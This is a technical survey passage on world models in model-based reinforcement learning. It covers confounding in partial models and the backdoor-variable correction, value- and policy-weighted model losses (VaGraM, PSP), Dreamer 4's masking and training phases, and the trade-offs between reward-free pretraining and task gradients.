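A model can also lack the relevant observations by design. *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues, 2020) studies partial models, which leave out some or all of the observations between the starting state and the outcome they predict.

In their example, an agent visits a forest and meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear with equal probability. Hugging the teddy bear gives a reward of 1, hugging the grizzly gives −0.5, and running away gives 0. A partial model predicts the reward for "visit forest, then hug" without being told which bear the agent met. If someone imposes the hug whatever the bear, the average reward is

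$$0.5\times1+0.5\times(-0.5)=0.25$$

But the model learns from recordings in which the agent saw the bear before acting. The table shows what the model predicts after training on different behaviour policies.

| How often the agent hugs teddies and runs from grizzlies | Share of recorded hugs given to a teddy | Predicted reward for "hug" |
|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 50% | 0.25 |
| 90% of the time | 90% | 0.85 |
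| Always | 100% | 1 |

The general formula for what the model learns is

$$p(r\mid s_0,a_0,a_1)=\sum_{s_1}\frac{p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1)}{\sum_{s_1'}p(s_1'\mid s_0,a_0)\,\pi(a_1\mid s_1')}\;p(r\mid s_1,a_1)$$

where $s_1$ is the encounter with one of the bears. For an imposed action, the fraction should be just $p(s_1\mid s_0,a_0)$. The bear is a confounder, a hidden cause of both the action and the reward. More recordings from the same policy or a larger network would not remove the error, because the prediction is correct for the recordings. Rezende and colleagues compare it to a medical model that learns that leaving hospital makes patients healthier.

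The error matters for planning if the agent can also stay at home for a reward of 0.6. The best policy in the forest earns only 0.5 on average, so the agent should stay home, but a planner that expects 0.85 or 1 from a hug goes to the forest.

### The backdoor correction

Rezende and colleagues correct the model by giving it a variable $b_t$ that carries all the influence of the agent's observations on its action, known as a backdoor variable. The agent first computes $b_t$ from its internal state and then chooses $a_t$ from $b_t$ alone. The model learns to predict $b_t$ from its own state $h_t$, and it takes both $b_t$ and $a_t$ as input for the next step. To evaluate a new policy $\psi$, it averages over the values that $b_t$ might take:

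$$p_\psi(y_{t+1}\mid h_t)=\sum_{b_t}p(b_t\mid h_t)\sum_{a_t}\psi(a_t\mid h_t,b_t)\;p\big(y_{t+1}\mid f(h_t,b_t,a_t)\big)$$

Here $y$ is the outcome to predict and $f$ computes the model's next state.

Let $b_t$ be the action the agent intends before exploration noise. An agent that always makes the right choice intends to hug only when the bear is a teddy, which is on half its visits. The corrected model can therefore learn that a hug gives 1 when the agent intends to hug and −0.5 when it intends to run. It predicts 0.25 for a hug imposed regardless of intention and 0.5 for a policy that follows the intention. Both are below the 0.6 for staying at home, so a planner stays there.

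The correction depends on exploration, because this agent hugs a grizzly only when noise changes its intended action. In their search experiments, Rezende and colleagues replaced the intended action with a random one 1% of the time. With two actions to choose from, the agent goes against its intention on only one step in 200, because half of the random actions match the intended one.

The corrected model also contains policy information by design, since it has to predict the behaviour policy's intended actions. Yet this information makes its predictions valid for more policies.

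$b_t$ could also be the probabilities the policy gives to each action, or the agent's whole internal state. The whole state is more informative but harder to predict, and its irrelevant details add noise to simulations. The choice of $b_t$ also limits which new policies the model can evaluate, because a policy that responds to anything other than the starting state, the actions and $b_t$ requires new recordings and retraining.

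### Experiments with corrected models

For the forest example, Rezende and colleagues calculated exactly what each kind of model would learn from 500 random policies. As the behaviour policy improved, the best return a planner could find in the uncorrected model rose towards 1, although the real maximum is 0.5. In the corrected model, that return never exceeded what the agent could get in the real environment, and plans made with the model were at least as good as the behaviour policy.

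They also trained policies entirely inside learned models, using recordings in which the agent visited the forest half the time and acted correctly there 90% of the time. Over 50 runs, policies trained in the uncorrected model earned an average reward below 0.6, less than the model predicted. With the corrected model, both the predicted and the real reward matched the optimum.

In a small version of Pac-Man with randomly moving ghosts, all the models learned from recordings of one pretrained policy. Planning with the corrected model found a much better policy than the pretrained one, and it scored visibly higher than planning with the uncorrected model.

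The last environment was a three-dimensional maze where food appeared at random on the left or the right. The models generated images of what the agent would see. The uncorrected model showed food too often, whereas the corrected model showed it in about half of its simulations, which is the correct rate. Later in training, as the policy became more deterministic, the corrected model also began to show food too often. Rezende and colleagues advise keeping some exploration noise to avoid this.

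### Which predictions in MuZero and Dreamer are partial

| Agent | Prediction | Can the policy confound it? |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Value and policy at the current position | No |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy after one action | No |
| MuZero | Reward, value and policy after two or more actions | Yes, if chance events occur in between |
| Dreamer | Next $z$, image, reward and continuation on replayed trajectories | Only if the memory has dropped something that influenced earlier actions |
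| Dreamer | The same predictions on imagined trajectories | Only if the memory has dropped something that influenced earlier actions |

MuZero's prediction after one action is sound as long as the starting latent state includes whatever the agent used to choose that action. The agent chose the second action after seeing the result of the first, but the model receives no observations after the starting state. In a deterministic environment, the starting state and the first action determine that result, so the model isn't missing any information. He et al. used environments without randomness, so unobserved chance events cannot explain the errors they found in MuZero's model.

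TD-MPC2 also predicts several steps ahead from one encoded observation and a recorded action sequence, so its later predictions have the same weakness in random environments.

In the version of the forest example where the agent could stay at home, MuZero-style search did surprisingly well even with an uncorrected model. Rezende and colleagues found several reasons in the search trees. The value after the first action is correct, which makes the search less likely to enter the forest. If the agent usually runs, the policy prior also helps, because the search rarely tries a hug. The search also averages the values it finds, so the correct early value loses its influence only after many simulations.

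Dreamer's world model receives every observation during training. The actor receives only $h_t$ and $z_t$, which the model also takes as input for its next step, so this pair can serve as the backdoor variable. In an imagined visit to the forest, the model would first sample one of the bears and then predict the result of hugging that bear.

This protection depends on what the memory keeps, as in the maze example. Old recordings can also weaken it, because an earlier actor may have responded to details that the current encoder no longer stores.

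### VaGraM: value slopes as weights

A critic or actor can also set the weights in the world model's own loss. The model then learns to predict some things more accurately than others, even if a stop-gradient keeps the actor and critic losses from updating it.

*Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) introduced VaGraM, which weights prediction errors by the slope of the critic. It applies to models that predict a robot's measured state, such as joint angles and speeds, rather than images. Earlier methods trained the model to make the value of the predicted next state match that of the real one. A model could achieve this by predicting a state far outside the recorded data, where the critic was unreliable.

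VaGraM uses the critic's slope at the real next state $s'$ instead. A first version of the loss for a prediction $\hat s'$ is

$$\Big(\sum_j \frac{\partial V}{\partial s'_j}\,(\hat s'_j-s'_j)\Big)^2$$

but errors in different parts of the state can cancel. If the slopes are 2 and 1 and the errors are 1 and −2, this loss is zero. Voelcker and colleagues therefore square each term separately:

$$L=\sum_j\Big(\frac{\partial V}{\partial s'_j}\Big)^2(\hat s'_j-s'_j)^2$$

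The same errors now give a loss of 8. Only the correct prediction gives zero, unless a slope is zero. An error in a number that doesn't affect the critic's output therefore adds nothing to the loss. The weights also depend on the policy, because the critic's slopes do.

Voelcker and colleagues tested the VaGraM loss on a simulated hopping robot, using MBPO, an agent that trains its policy on short sequences generated by a learned model. With a standard-sized model, VaGraM and ordinary training both reached a return of about 3,200. When they reduced the model to two layers of 64 units, the agent with ordinary training couldn't keep the robot upright, while the agent with VaGraM performed nearly as well as before.

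They then added irrelevant numbers with their own complicated dynamics to the robot's observations. Adding five made little difference. With 15, VaGraM scored significantly higher than ordinary training, and with 20, neither method could reliably stabilise the robot. Each comparison used 16 runs.

VaGraM's results on standard tasks are weaker. An earlier version of the paper reported incorrect results for these tasks because of a bug. In the corrected experiments, VaGraM matched ordinary training on two tasks but was unstable on a four-legged robot, where the critic's slopes varied sharply between states. Normalising the critic fixed this but lowered performance on the other two tasks. The method also creates a loop, because the model's loss depends on a critic that learns from the model's output. Voelcker and colleagues weakened the loop by training the critic mostly on real data at first.

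### Policy-Shaped Prediction: the actor decides which pixels count

Hutson, Kauvar and Haber (2024), in *Policy-shaped prediction*, extended the idea to images and replaced the critic's slope with the actor's. Their method, PSP, changes how DreamerV3 weights its image loss:

1. Add up the numbers in the actor's output and measure how sensitive the sum is to each pixel of the input image.
2. Divide the image into objects with a pretrained segmentation model, and give every pixel the average sensitivity of its object, $S_i$.
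3. Rescale these values so that they average 1 across the image, and mix them with a uniform weight:

$$w_i=0.9\,\frac{S_i}{\bar S}+0.1$$

If a robot fills a tenth of the image and the policy depends only on the robot pixels, each robot pixel gets a weight of 9.1 and each background pixel gets 0.1. The uniform part of the weighting, 0.1 for every pixel, keeps the rest of the scene available to a policy that hasn't yet learned which parts matter.

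Reconstructing the different wallpaper in rooms P and Q discourages the model from merging the rooms, but PSP can remove this protection. Once the agent always goes right and ignores the wallpaper, PSP could give the wallpaper a weight close to 0.1 in the image loss, which makes merging easier. Stopping the actor loss's gradients from reaching the model would not prevent this, because the policy still affects the model through the image loss.

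PSP also adds a head that predicts the previous action from the encoded image, but it subtracts this head's gradient from the encoder's update. This trains the encoder to discard information about the action, whereas MuDreamer trains its encoder to keep it. Hutson and colleagues reason that the memory already receives the action, so extracting it from the image as well wastes capacity.

The main test used backgrounds that were complicated but fully predictable. Each was a grid of random colours determined by the previous action and the time elapsed in the episode. A model could learn all 2,500 backgrounds, but they were useless for controlling the robot. The table gives average scores over three runs. DrQ-v2 is an agent without a world model, and the "best alternative" is the highest score among three other world-model agents, all designed to ignore distractions.

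| Task and background | DreamerV3 | PSP | Best alternative | DrQ-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running, predictable grids | 158.4 | 383.1 | 200.4 | 565.1 |
| Standing, predictable grids | 4.6 | 128.5 | 3.8 | 210.3 |
| Running, plain | 521.1 | 712.3 | 908.4 | 736.0 |
| Standing, plain | 867.4 | 865.6 | 897.9 | 752.9 |
| Running, driving videos | 243.8 | 408.6 | 548.5 | 364.4 |
| Standing, driving videos | 173.7 | 417.7 | 561.8 | 781.1 |

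PSP beat the other world-model agents on the predictable backgrounds, though only one of its three runs learned to stand. DreamerV3's reconstructions showed the background accurately but not the running robot, while PSP's showed the robot's hind leg.

The ablations leave it unclear how much of the improvement comes from the policy's weights. On the running task with predictable backgrounds, adding only the action head to DreamerV3 raised the score from 158.4 to 324.4. Adding the policy's weights as well, averaged over objects, raised it to 383.1. With the weights but no action head, the score was only 231.2.

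Hutson and colleagues expected the actor's gradients to be more informative than the critic's, because choosing an action can require finer detail than judging how good a state is. But the version with the highest score on this task, 445.7, used weights based on the critic, without segmentation or the action head. Its scores varied widely between runs, and it did worst on the plain background.

The PSP paper reports that the method adapted quickly when the task or the distraction changed, but acknowledges that it may make the world model more task-specific. The paper does not probe the latent states or test the model's predictions under another policy.

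### Later work on weighted losses

Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025) show in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* that value-based model losses, including MuZero's, don't always recover the correct model and value function when used in the usual way. They propose corrections and find that stochastic models have advantages even where a deterministic model can predict values accurately.

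*Diagnosing JEPA World Models with Action-Conditioned Predictive Consistency* (2026) cites PSP. Other recent methods also choose which pixels to reconstruct, though not always with a policy. *Segment to Focus* (2026) uses a segmentation mask and ignores reconstruction errors outside it. The model's predictions then show the agent sharply but blur everything outside the mask. This shows how strongly the weights in an image loss can determine what a model represents.

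*StarWM* instead trains an attention map to find the parts of the image that reveal the agent's actions or stay consistent over time. A stop-gradient prevents the reconstruction loss from changing the map. The method can miss important objects that the agent moves only indirectly. On a ball-in-cup task, it scored 98 with random background images, and 303 when reward prediction also trained the map. The policy can still influence the map through the data, because predicting actions depends on the behaviour policy.

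*Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) uses a rule close to PSP's. The method covers small patches of an image, measures how much the controller's action changes, and gives more weight to pixels where the change is large. A second loss penalises the model if its generated image leads the controller to a different action than the real image would. Both losses suit a model that has to predict how one controller behaves, but they do little to preserve details that only a different controller would use.

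## Ways to separate the world model from the policy, and their costs

To keep a world model after its policy changes, a designer has to decide which losses may train the model and which inputs it may use to make predictions. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which restricts both. Other agents receive task rewards only after their world model has learned from exploration.

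### Dreamer 4's three training phases

Dreamer 4 replaces the RSSM with a tokenizer and a transformer. The tokenizer compresses each video frame into a code, a set of vectors from which it can reconstruct the frame. The transformer predicts the next frame's code from the codes and actions so far. It handles the codes and actions as tokens, which are vectors that take information from one another, and a mask determines which tokens each one can use. The latent state is therefore split between the codes, which hold what the camera shows, and the transformer's internal activations, which combine the codes with the history.

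| Phase | Losses | Weights that change |
|---|---|---|
| 1. World model pretraining | Image reconstruction, then prediction of image codes | The tokenizer, then the transformer |
| 2. Agent finetuning | Prediction of image codes, recorded actions and rewards | The transformer, policy head and reward head |
| 3. Imagination training | Policy and value losses on imagined trajectories | The policy and value heads |

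Hafner and colleagues trained their agent on 2,541 hours of recorded Minecraft play, without any interaction with the game. They froze the tokenizer after training it, so policy and reward gradients never changed the image codes.

The transformer is less protected. In phase 2, its policy loss is a next-action loss, which trains the agent to predict the recorded player's actions up to eight steps ahead. Representing anything that helps predict the player's choices lowers this loss, even if it has no effect on the reward, as with the lamp at the delivery robot's junction. Hafner and colleagues also keep training on the image-code loss in this phase "to preserve existing capabilities".

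In phase 3, the transformer is frozen and the policy is improved inside it. Training the whole transformer in this phase reportedly brings small further benefits but takes more computation. It would also require continuing the prediction, reward and cloning losses so that the transformer keeps the abilities they trained.

### What the attention mask blocks

Phase 2 adds agent tokens to the transformer. They receive the current task, such as mining a diamond, and their outputs feed the policy and reward heads. Agent tokens can attend to all other tokens, but no other token can attend to them. Hafner and colleagues call this "crucial for avoiding causal confusion", because the task should influence the predicted future only through actions.

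The mask matters because the task labels come from events in the recordings, so a label can reveal how a sequence ends. Suppose that breaking a block uncovers a diamond 1% of the time in all recordings, but 20% of the time in sequences labelled "mine a diamond". If the tokens that predict the next frame could attend to the label, the model would learn to predict a diamond 20% of the time under that task. The agent would then practise in a simulation where setting the task makes diamonds more common. With the mask, changing the task doesn't affect the prediction if the history and actions stay the same.

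The mask does not correct for a biased choice of recordings. In Dreamer 4's later training, half of the sequences are chosen because the player accomplished one of the tasks. If the image-code loss used both halves, and both contained the same number of broken blocks, the model in the example would learn a rate of 10.5% without using any label. Hafner and colleagues therefore apply this loss only to the half drawn uniformly from the recordings, "to avoid optimistic generations". The cloning loss uses only the successful half.

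### How policy and reward losses still reach shared weights

The mask controls which tokens each token can attend to in the forward pass. Gradients flow backwards along the same connections, from the policy head to the agent tokens and then to every token they attended to. The computations for those tokens use weights that also predict the next frame.

A small example shows the two directions separately. Let a shared weight $w$ turn an observation $x$ into a world token $u = wx$, and let the model predict $3u$ for the next frame. An agent token adds the task $q$ to $u$, and the policy head outputs the sum, $u + q$. With $x = 2$, $w = 1$ and $q = 1$, the prediction is 6 and the policy output is 3. Changing the task to $q = 5$ raises the policy output to 7, but the prediction stays at 6 because the mask keeps $q$ out of $u$.

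If $q = 1$ again and the policy output should have been 2, the gradient of half the squared error with respect to $w$ is $1 \times 2 = 2$. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 lowers $w$ to 0.8, which changes the predicted frame from 6 to 4.8 for every task. If 6 was correct, the image-code loss will raise $w$ again. A large transformer has many more weights and can often lower both losses together, for instance by storing the player's habits in features that the frame prediction doesn't use. Its activations would then contain policy information without losing any facts about the environment.

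A stop-gradient on what the agent tokens read would protect the shared weights from the policy and reward losses, but the policy and reward heads would then have to work with features learned through frame prediction. Dreamer 4 doesn't use this stop-gradient in phase 2, and it freezes the transformer in phase 3, after the policy and reward losses have trained it. Only the transformer saved at the end of phase 1 is unchanged by policy or reward gradients. Anyone who wants to evaluate outside policies could keep that copy and train a detached reward head on it.

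Freezing the transformer in phase 3 also prevents new experience from correcting it in the states the improved policy reaches. Dreamer 4 limits this problem by penalising the policy for moving away from the cloned policy, much as MuZero's prior keeps its search near familiar actions. The resulting agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of hour-long episodes and found a diamond in 0.7%.

Hafner and colleagues also tested the world model with people choosing the actions. Players completed 14 of 16 tasks inside Dreamer 4, compared with 5 in the large version of Oasis, an earlier Minecraft model. After a player had placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in large structures that the player had not built. Hafner and colleagues attributed this to Oasis modeling the game's mechanics poorly, but we would also expect it from a model that predicts what players usually do next. The test comes closer than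 most to using an outside policy, although Dreamer 4's training data also came from human players. It doesn't measure the mask's contribution, because it didn't include a version without the mask.

### What reward finetuning did to the world model

In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) measured how the gradient from one task loss affects a model of this kind. They built a smaller version of Dreamer 4 with the same one-way mask and trained it on recordings from 200 simulated control tasks. They then continued training two versions of the dynamics model for 30,000 steps, one with a reward head whose gradient flowed back into the dynamics model and one with no reward loss.

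| Measure on held-out recordings | Without reward loss | With reward loss |
|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction in decibels (higher is better) | 35.67 | 35.68 |
| Sensitivity to actions (higher is better) | 1.67 | 1.62 |
| Advantage over repeating the last frame, in decibels (higher is better) | 3.01 | 3.14 |
| Change after decoding and re-encoding a prediction (lower is better) | 1.306 | 1.318 |
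| Instability while generating a frame (lower is better) | 0.304 | 0.286 |
| Disagreement between random seeds (lower is better) | 0.515 | 0.510 |

Sensitivity to actions measures how much worse predictions become when the model receives actions from the wrong recordings. Hansen and Wang treat a value below 1.1 as a sign that the model ignores actions.

Hansen and Wang found no significant difference between the two versions. The reconstruction score could not have shown one, because it depends only on the tokenizer, which the reward gradient can't reach. Relative to equally long training without rewards, reward finetuning changed sensitivity to actions by −0.05 and the advantage over a repeated frame by +0.13 decibels. The differences were larger when Hansen and Wang drew the data for the dynamics model's extra training evenly from all tasks, instead of in proportion to the number of frames.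 Sensitivity to actions then ended 0.27 higher than in the original model and the advantage over a repeated frame 0.68 decibels higher, though some of this may come from the extra training itself.

This is the cleanest available comparison of a Dreamer 4 model with and without a reward gradient. The recordings include random, expert and deliberately disturbed behaviour, so the test covers more than one policy. But it tests only the reward head, not the policy loss, which is the more likely source of habits. The 200 tasks also have many different rewards, which should constrain the model more broadly than a single reward would, as Vakalis's experiments on supervision rank suggest. An average over 200 tasks could hide a loss of accuracy on a few rare actions. Hansen and Wang measured predicted images and did not probe the activations for policy information.

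### Pretraining without task rewards

A stricter separation keeps task gradients out of the world model until it has finished learning from exploration. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, reward gradients and the replay critic loss train an exploring agent's world model only when the agent adapts to a task. The critic loss then has a weight of 0.3. If an agent learns a task from the start, both train its world model throughout. The loss for predicting whether an episode continues always trains the world model, so some information about failure can enter even without rewards.

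The study used a simulated two-legged robot called Walker to test whether such models transfer better. Standing, walking and running share the same body and physics but have different rewards. Every agent spent one million steps in the standing environment. One agent learned from the reward for standing, while the others explored for intrinsic rewards, which depend on something other than the task, such as the model's prediction error. The researchers then trained new actors and critics for all three tasks inside each world model, without collecting more experience.

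They measured transfer by

$$\text{gain}=100\times\frac{J_{\text{explorer}}-J_{\text{stand}}}{J_{\text{task}}}$$

where $J_{\text{explorer}}$ and $J_{\text{stand}}$ are the returns of policies trained in the two kinds of world model, and $J_{\text{task}}$ is the return of an agent that practised the task itself. For running, $J_{\text{task}}$ is about 553, so an extra 55 points of return count as a gain of about 10. A positive gain means that the exploring agent's model was more useful than the standing agent's, and not that its policy beat an agent trained on running.

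Curiosity, which rewards surprising or uncertain predictions, gave the best transfer. The best exploring agents produced models that supported control as well or nearly as well as training on the task. With camera images, curiosity and rewards for visiting rare states still worked well, but agents rewarded for producing distinguishable behaviours did much worse.

These results support exploration, but they don't isolate the effect of task gradients. The standing agent's world model received reward and value gradients, and it also learned from recordings of an agent trying to stand. Those recordings probably contained few of the movements needed for running, so the model could have transferred poorly even if every task gradient had stopped at the latent state. Two more agents would separate the causes: one trained on the standing agent's recordings without task gradients, and one trained on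 a curious agent's recordings with task gradients.

### How much the data alone can change

Hansen and Wang's finetuning experiments show how much the recordings can matter. They adapted the same pretrained model to ten new tasks, mixed with ten familiar ones, and changed only who had collected the data. Each source supplied 50 recordings per task. The table gives each model's advantage over a repeated frame on the new tasks, in decibels, separately for held-out recordings of experts and of people playing freely. The last column gives the score, from 0 to 1, of a planner that used each model.

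| Source of the new data | Predicting expert play | Predicting human play | Planning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 1.74 | 3.59 | 0.228 |
| Expert policy | 2.64 | 3.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 2.20 | 5.58 | 0.362 |
| Curiosity | 2.66 | 3.35 | 0.325 |
| All sources combined | 3.41 | 4.63 | 0.390 |

The model trained on expert data predicted human play worse than the model trained on random actions did. The model trained on human play predicted human play far better, but predicted expert play worse than the expert-trained model did. The behaviour policy thus changed which policies the model could predict, even though the losses were unchanged. These differences are much larger than those from reward finetuning, although the two experiments used different tasks, so the comparison is inexact.

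A designer who stops task gradients but collects data from only one policy may therefore gain little. Planning scores wouldn't reveal the problem, since models trained on expert and human data both scored 0.362, while their predictions of human play differed by 2.54 decibels.

### What reward-free pretraining costs

Exploring first may take more steps than it saves on a single task. In the survival game Craftax, the agents in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* explored for five million steps before they adapted to the task. After 500,000 steps of practice on it, the best one scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch for the same number of steps scored 5.9. The agent trained from scratch needed about 3.1 million steps to catch up.

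Pretraining therefore saved about 2.6 million steps of task practice but required five million steps of exploration. If it saved a similar number on other tasks, the model would have to be used for two tasks to reduce the total number of steps. Pretraining could be worthwhile sooner where exploration is easier than practice, for example if someone has to supply the rewards by hand. The adapted agent also kept its old recordings, so the saving doesn't come from the world model alone.

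Before adaptation, the best exploring agent in Craftax reached only 51% of the performance of an agent trained with task rewards. On many of the simpler robot tasks, exploring agents reached about 100%. Craftax rewards long chains of achievements, such as gathering materials and then making a tool, and an agent that explores without task rewards may rarely complete them. In a simulated kitchen, no exploring agent could open a hinged cabinet, and only one of the 24 methods ever succeeded with a stove burner.

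Freezing the world model protects it from the policy, but the policy can still adapt to the model's mistakes. Longer policy training in the frozen model also does not make up for missing experience. In Craftax, 50,000 policy updates gave better initial performance than 5,000, but 500,000 brought no further improvement. The longer the policy trained in the frozen model, the worse it later adapted to the real game. The researchers suspect that the policy settled into what the model already predicted well and neglected the transitions needed for further progress.

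### Replacing reconstruction while keeping task gradients

A world model trained without task gradients needs another loss to put information into its latent state. Most Dreamer agents use image reconstruction, which can use up capacity on irrelevant detail. Three methods from 2026 remove the image decoder and train the latent state to match or predict an embedding, the vector that the image encoder produces for a frame. *Dreamer-CDP* predicts the current frame's embedding from the recurrent memory before the model receives that frame. *R2-Dreamer* (Morihira, Nahar and colleagues, 2026) matches the latent state to the current frame's embedding. *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger* (Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026) introduces NE-Dreamer, which predicts the next frame's embedding from the history.

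These changes replace the image loss but keep most or all of DreamerV3's task losses, so none of them separates the world model from the task.

| Agent | Task losses that still train the encoder | Result compared with DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer-CDP | Reward, continuation | Crafter score of 16.2% against 14.5%, but total reward of 9.8 against 11.7 |
| R2-Dreamer | Reward, continuation, value | Similar on standard robot tasks, much better with tiny objects |
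| NE-Dreamer | Reward, continuation | Similar on standard robot tasks, much better on four memory and navigation tasks |

NE-Dreamer's world model may also receive a value gradient. Bredis and colleagues list only reward and continuation in the world model's loss, but they built the agent on R2-Dreamer's code and otherwise followed DreamerV3.

Dreamer-CDP achieved a slightly higher score on Crafter, a simplified version of Minecraft, but collected less reward overall. The difference in score is within the variation between training runs. The two results differ because the score, unlike total reward, gives more weight to occasionally unlocking a new achievement than to unlocking a familiar one more reliably.

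Its ablations show how much a reward gradient can matter without a decoder. Stopping the reward gradient lowered the Crafter score from 16.2% to 12.7%, and removing the embedding loss lowered it to 3.2%. The embedding loss therefore mattered more, but the reward gradient helped more clearly than in DreamerV2, which also learned from reconstruction. Morihira and colleagues also found that an agent with task losses but no decoder or embedding loss did poorly on robot tasks.

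R2-Dreamer shows how a loss can fill the latent state without favouring whatever covers the most pixels. A linear layer first projects the latent state to the same size as the embedding. If $C_{ij}$ is the correlation, across a training batch, between feature $i$ of the projected latent state and feature $j$ of the embedding, the loss is

$$\sum_i(1-C_{ii})^2+\alpha\sum_{i\neq j}C_{ij}^2$$

The first sum is small if each feature is strongly correlated with its counterpart. The second, weighted by $\alpha$, discourages different features from carrying the same information. A constant latent state has no correlation with anything, so it adds 1 to the loss for every feature. If the encoder has a feature that tracks a tiny ball, that feature counts as much as one that tracks the whole background.

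NE-Dreamer trains its world model to predict the next frame's embedding, which pushes the latent states to retain information over time. When Bredis and colleagues used the current frame's embedding as the target instead, most of NE-Dreamer's advantage on the memory tasks disappeared. They also trained a decoder to reconstruct images from frozen latent states. Important objects stayed visible in the images decoded from NE-Dreamer's states, but appeared briefly and then faded in those from DreamerV3 and R2-Dreamer. These images are direct evidence of what the latent states contain, but the comparison rests on selected examples judged by eye.

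If a next-frame predictor doesn't receive the action that leads to the next frame, it has to predict an average over what the policy usually does, which can introduce policy information. The version of NE-Dreamer in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* avoids this by including the current action in the history.

Removing the decoder also saves computation. Morihira and colleagues trained R2-Dreamer for a million steps in 4.4 hours, compared with 7.0 hours for their own version of DreamerV3 and 6.6 for the original code. But nobody can view the model's predictions without training a separate decoder, and the model retains small details only if its encoder has learned to represent them.

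### The case for letting task gradients in

Task gradients are most useful when the latent state can't hold everything and the other losses favour the wrong details. Suppose a ball covers 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 greyscale image. If the model leaves out the ball, each of these pixels is wrong by 0.5, which adds $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ to the squared error. Leaving out a faint background pattern makes each of the other 4,092 pixels wrong by only 0.02, but this adds about 1.64 in total, so a latent state with room for only one of them will keep the pattern.

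A reward loss can reverse this. If knowing the ball's position would lower the reward loss by 1 on every step, storing the position would lower the total loss by 2. Storing the pattern would still lower it by 1.64, so the encoder should now keep the ball's position.

The same calculation shows that the argument no longer holds if the ball matters only for an action that the agent takes on 5% of steps. The reward loss then contributes 0.05, so the total for the ball is 1.05, which is again lower than the total for the pattern. To reverse this, a designer would have to make the weight of the reward loss almost 13 times as large, which would also strengthen every shortcut that predicts rewards for the agent's usual actions.

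Morihira and colleagues tested agents on DMC-Subtle, a set of five robot tasks with small objects. They shrank a ball to a twelfth of its size, for example, and a target to a third. R2-Dreamer, which replaces the image loss, did much better than DreamerV3, and its policy responded most strongly to the part of the image that contained the target. This confirms that models trained on reconstruction can miss small objects. DreamerV3 had the same reward and value losses as R2-Dreamer, so the task gradients weren't enough to fix the problem on these tasks.

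MuDreamer's large advantage with driving videos as backgrounds is stronger evidence for task-related losses, although its action prediction may explain part of the advantage. Morihira and colleagues expect R2-Dreamer to handle moving backgrounds too, but have not tested this.

If the agent's task won't change, it is reasonable to let task gradients train the world model, particularly when the model is small or the observation loss is weak. The latent state can then reasonably drop facts that never affect the reward under any sensible policy. With a large model and an image loss that already captures the important objects, task gradients help less, as the similar scores in DreamerV3's gradient ablation suggest.

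Separation is most justified when someone will reuse the model with new rewards or unfamiliar policies, because nobody can know in advance which details that were irrelevant to the original task will matter. It also requires recordings of the relevant actions and a latent state large enough to store their consequences. If the model has too little capacity and the task gradients are stopped, the image loss determines what the latent state retains, so the state may encode the wallpaper instead of a ball that the task depends on.

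A designer can also delay the choice by saving a copy of the model after reward-free exploration and adapting another copy to the task. The adapted copy can specialise without removing anything from the original. This requires more storage and a second round of training, and the saved copy will lack anything new the agent encounters during adaptation unless the designer also trains it on the new recordings, with the task gradients still stopped.
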